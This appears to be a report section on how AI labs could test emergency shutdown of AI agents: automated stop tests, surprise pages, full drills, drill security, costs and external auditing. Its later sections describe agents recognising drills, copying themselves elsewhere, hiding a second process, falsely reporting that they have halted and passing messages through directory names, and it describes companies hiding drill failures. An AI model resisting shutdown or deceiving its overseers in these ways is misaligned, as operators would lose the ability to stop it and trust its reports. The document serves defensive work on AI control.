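Software can run 300 stop tests overnight and repeat them after every update, but it can't test whether an engineer hears the phone. A laboratory could use three kinds of test, with numbers like these:

| Test | What it covers | Tests a year | Highest failure rate left open if all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated stop** | The gate accepts the command and test agents halt | 3,000 | 0.1% |
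| **Surprise page** | An engineer answers, logs in and stops a dummy agent | 240 | 1.2% |
| **Full drill** | Every step from the first warning to a safe restart | 12 | 22% |

With 240 surprise pages, each of ten engineers would get two a month. Each page takes a few minutes and interrupts no real work, but more pages might start to cause the alarm fatigue that hospital staff know well.

Adding the first two limits gives a failure rate below 1.3%, but only for the steps those two tests cover, and with only about 90% confidence, because each limit has its own chance of being wrong. The tests leave out important steps, such as whether an engineer recognises an ambiguous warning and whether thousands of busy agents halt as reliably as a few test agents. Repeating them can't reveal faults in those steps, just as repeating a partial test of a shutdown valve can't reveal faults in the parts it never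 reaches. The full drills cover those steps, but on their own they only support the 22% figure.

A large number of tests can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If all 3,000 automated tests use the same service credential, they test the halting software 3,000 times but provide almost no evidence about the credentials that ten engineers carry. A laboratory should vary the credentials, machines and times of day across tests.

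Splitting the full drills among different conditions leaves even fewer drills for each one. After two successful drills with a lost phone, the failure rate for that condition could still be as high as 78%. A handful of drills therefore can't show how often each condition causes trouble, but they are still worth holding because they can show whether someone who has lost their phone has any workable way to stop the system.

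### Whether a drill helps attackers

A drill can create new ways to attack a system. Staff might set up temporary passwords for it, switch off alerts to avoid confusion, or get used to seeing strange commands. Song and colleagues warn that emergency procedures must not introduce new vulnerabilities. They also describe verifying that emergency mechanisms can withstand human error and exploitation by capable AI systems as a significant challenge, which they pose as a problem for researchers without proposing a test.

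Most of the technical risk comes from giving the drill special treatment. If testers use the ordinary channel, ordinary credentials and the usual alerts, the drill gives attackers no new way in. It should have no mode that suppresses alarms, because an intruder who found that mode could use it too.

An attacker who knows the date of a drill could strike that day and hope that staff dismiss the signs as part of the exercise. One person who isn't taking part should hold a list of every planted event, so that anything not on the list counts as real. That person must be reachable throughout the drill and able to end it at once.

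The list and the results then become sensitive. A report showing that stops usually fail on the night shift would help an attacker, and possibly an AI agent trying to avoid being stopped. Agents that can read 956 stored secrets could presumably also read a drill calendar, so the laboratory should keep drill plans on systems its agents can't reach. It could also delay publishing details until it has fixed the faults.

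### The cost of stopping real work

Stopping a frontier laboratory's work can be very expensive. After the July attack, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It used the time to improve security. A drill would be much shorter, but repeated drills can still be expensive. If a group of machines costs $100,000 an hour and each drill leaves it idle for two hours, twelve drills a year cost $2.4 million.

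A laboratory could reduce the cost of testing by stopping a small random share of its agents each month and stopping all of them only once or twice a year, during planned maintenance. Training software regularly saves its progress, so a stop just after a save would lose little work, but it would be an easier test than a real emergency, which could come at any moment. Small stops are also easier than full ones, because a control server that handles 100 stop commands may fail under 10,000. A laboratory that runs small stops can therefore run full stops less often, but it still needs them.

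Real pauses also provide evidence. A laboratory that has to halt its training for security reasons can time every step and check the result from outside with almost no extra work.

Drills are much better at testing whether people can stop a system than whether they will, because a drill can't reproduce the business consequences of a real shutdown. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, tells Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is easy to build, because a shutdown disrupts operations and weakens a company's competitive position. An engineer who stops a test run in under a minute may hesitate over a run that the company has spent months preparing.

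OpenAI's 30-minute rule helps with this, because the person on call needs a reason to let the agents continue and doesn't need to prove they are dangerous. A drill can check whether people follow the rule when the evidence is unclear. It would be a bad sign if they kept asking for more time.

### Models that recognise a drill

An AI system may behave differently when it infers that it is in a simulation. Song and colleagues say researchers have already observed this problem. An agent that stops in every drill might therefore still resist in an emergency.

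This matters most for channels that need the model's cooperation, such as a typed instruction to stop. The laboratory can test these without simulation by cancelling a small random fraction of real tasks and recording what the agents do next. The agents would have nothing artificial to recognise, and the sample could still be large. But most ordinary tasks have low stakes. An agent that readily abandons a spreadsheet might still resist an order that would lead to its retraining, and cancelling thousands of spreadsheet tasks can't rule that out.

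Override channels that work without the model's cooperation are easier to test. If the laboratory cuts the power to a machine, the software on it stops whether or not it has recognised that the shutdown is a drill. But a capable agent could already have copied itself elsewhere, so the tester needs an opponent that tries to escape.

Song and colleagues describe a method in which researchers build simplified AI systems with a known fault, called model organisms, to check whether a safety measure works. A laboratory could build an agent that deliberately resists being stopped, for example by restarting itself, hiding a second process or falsely reporting that it has halted. Staff would then try to stop it in a sealed environment. Because the builders know exactly what the agent does, they can tell whether the stop worked. However, they can only give it tricks they have thought of, and real agents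 may use others. OpenAI, for example, didn't expect its agents to use directory names as a message board.

A laboratory can use drills to find out how much an override channel depends on the model's cooperation, and then reduce that dependence. Drills can't prove that a model would never resist an override.

### Companies that mark their own work

A company that runs its own drills can make them easy, as it could with the shutdown demonstration in California's recommendations. It could also leave failures out of its results. If a channel fails one time in five, the company could run fifteen drills, call the three expected failures "rehearsals", and report twelve successes out of twelve.

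Registering each drill with an outsider before it starts would make failures harder to hide. The outsider could choose the date, the condition and the person who has to respond. The company would report how many drills it started, completed and cancelled. The licensed auditors that California's experts have proposed could do this job.

According to Scribner, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking one part of the chain at Anthropic, the system for monitoring agents. It found several unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. An outsider could test the stop controls in the same way, but the company would have to trust them a lot, and an attacker might steal the credentials they use to order a surprise shutdown. It would be safer to let the outsider choose the test and have an employee send the command.

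An auditor would also need to check the company's records. Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on technology governance, proposed a way to do this in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026). In a proof drill, a team takes one recent decision that an AI system influenced and reconstructs it from records within a fixed time. Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work.

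His example is a company that uses AI to sort customer complaints. An examiner asks why the system gave one safety complaint a low priority. The team has to produce a record of what the system received and recommended, any changes a person made, which version was running, where the important information came from, and who was responsible for reviewing the decision. If it can't, the company fixes the gap and tries again.

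Proof drills test whether a company can explain a past decision, not whether a command gets through. A company could pass one by producing perfect records of a stop command that failed. Proof drills would still be useful alongside stop drills, because a claim of twelve successful stop drills means little if nobody can reconstruct what happened in any of them. An auditor could pick one of the twelve, ask for its records, and then ask the engineer on call to stop an agent that afternoon.
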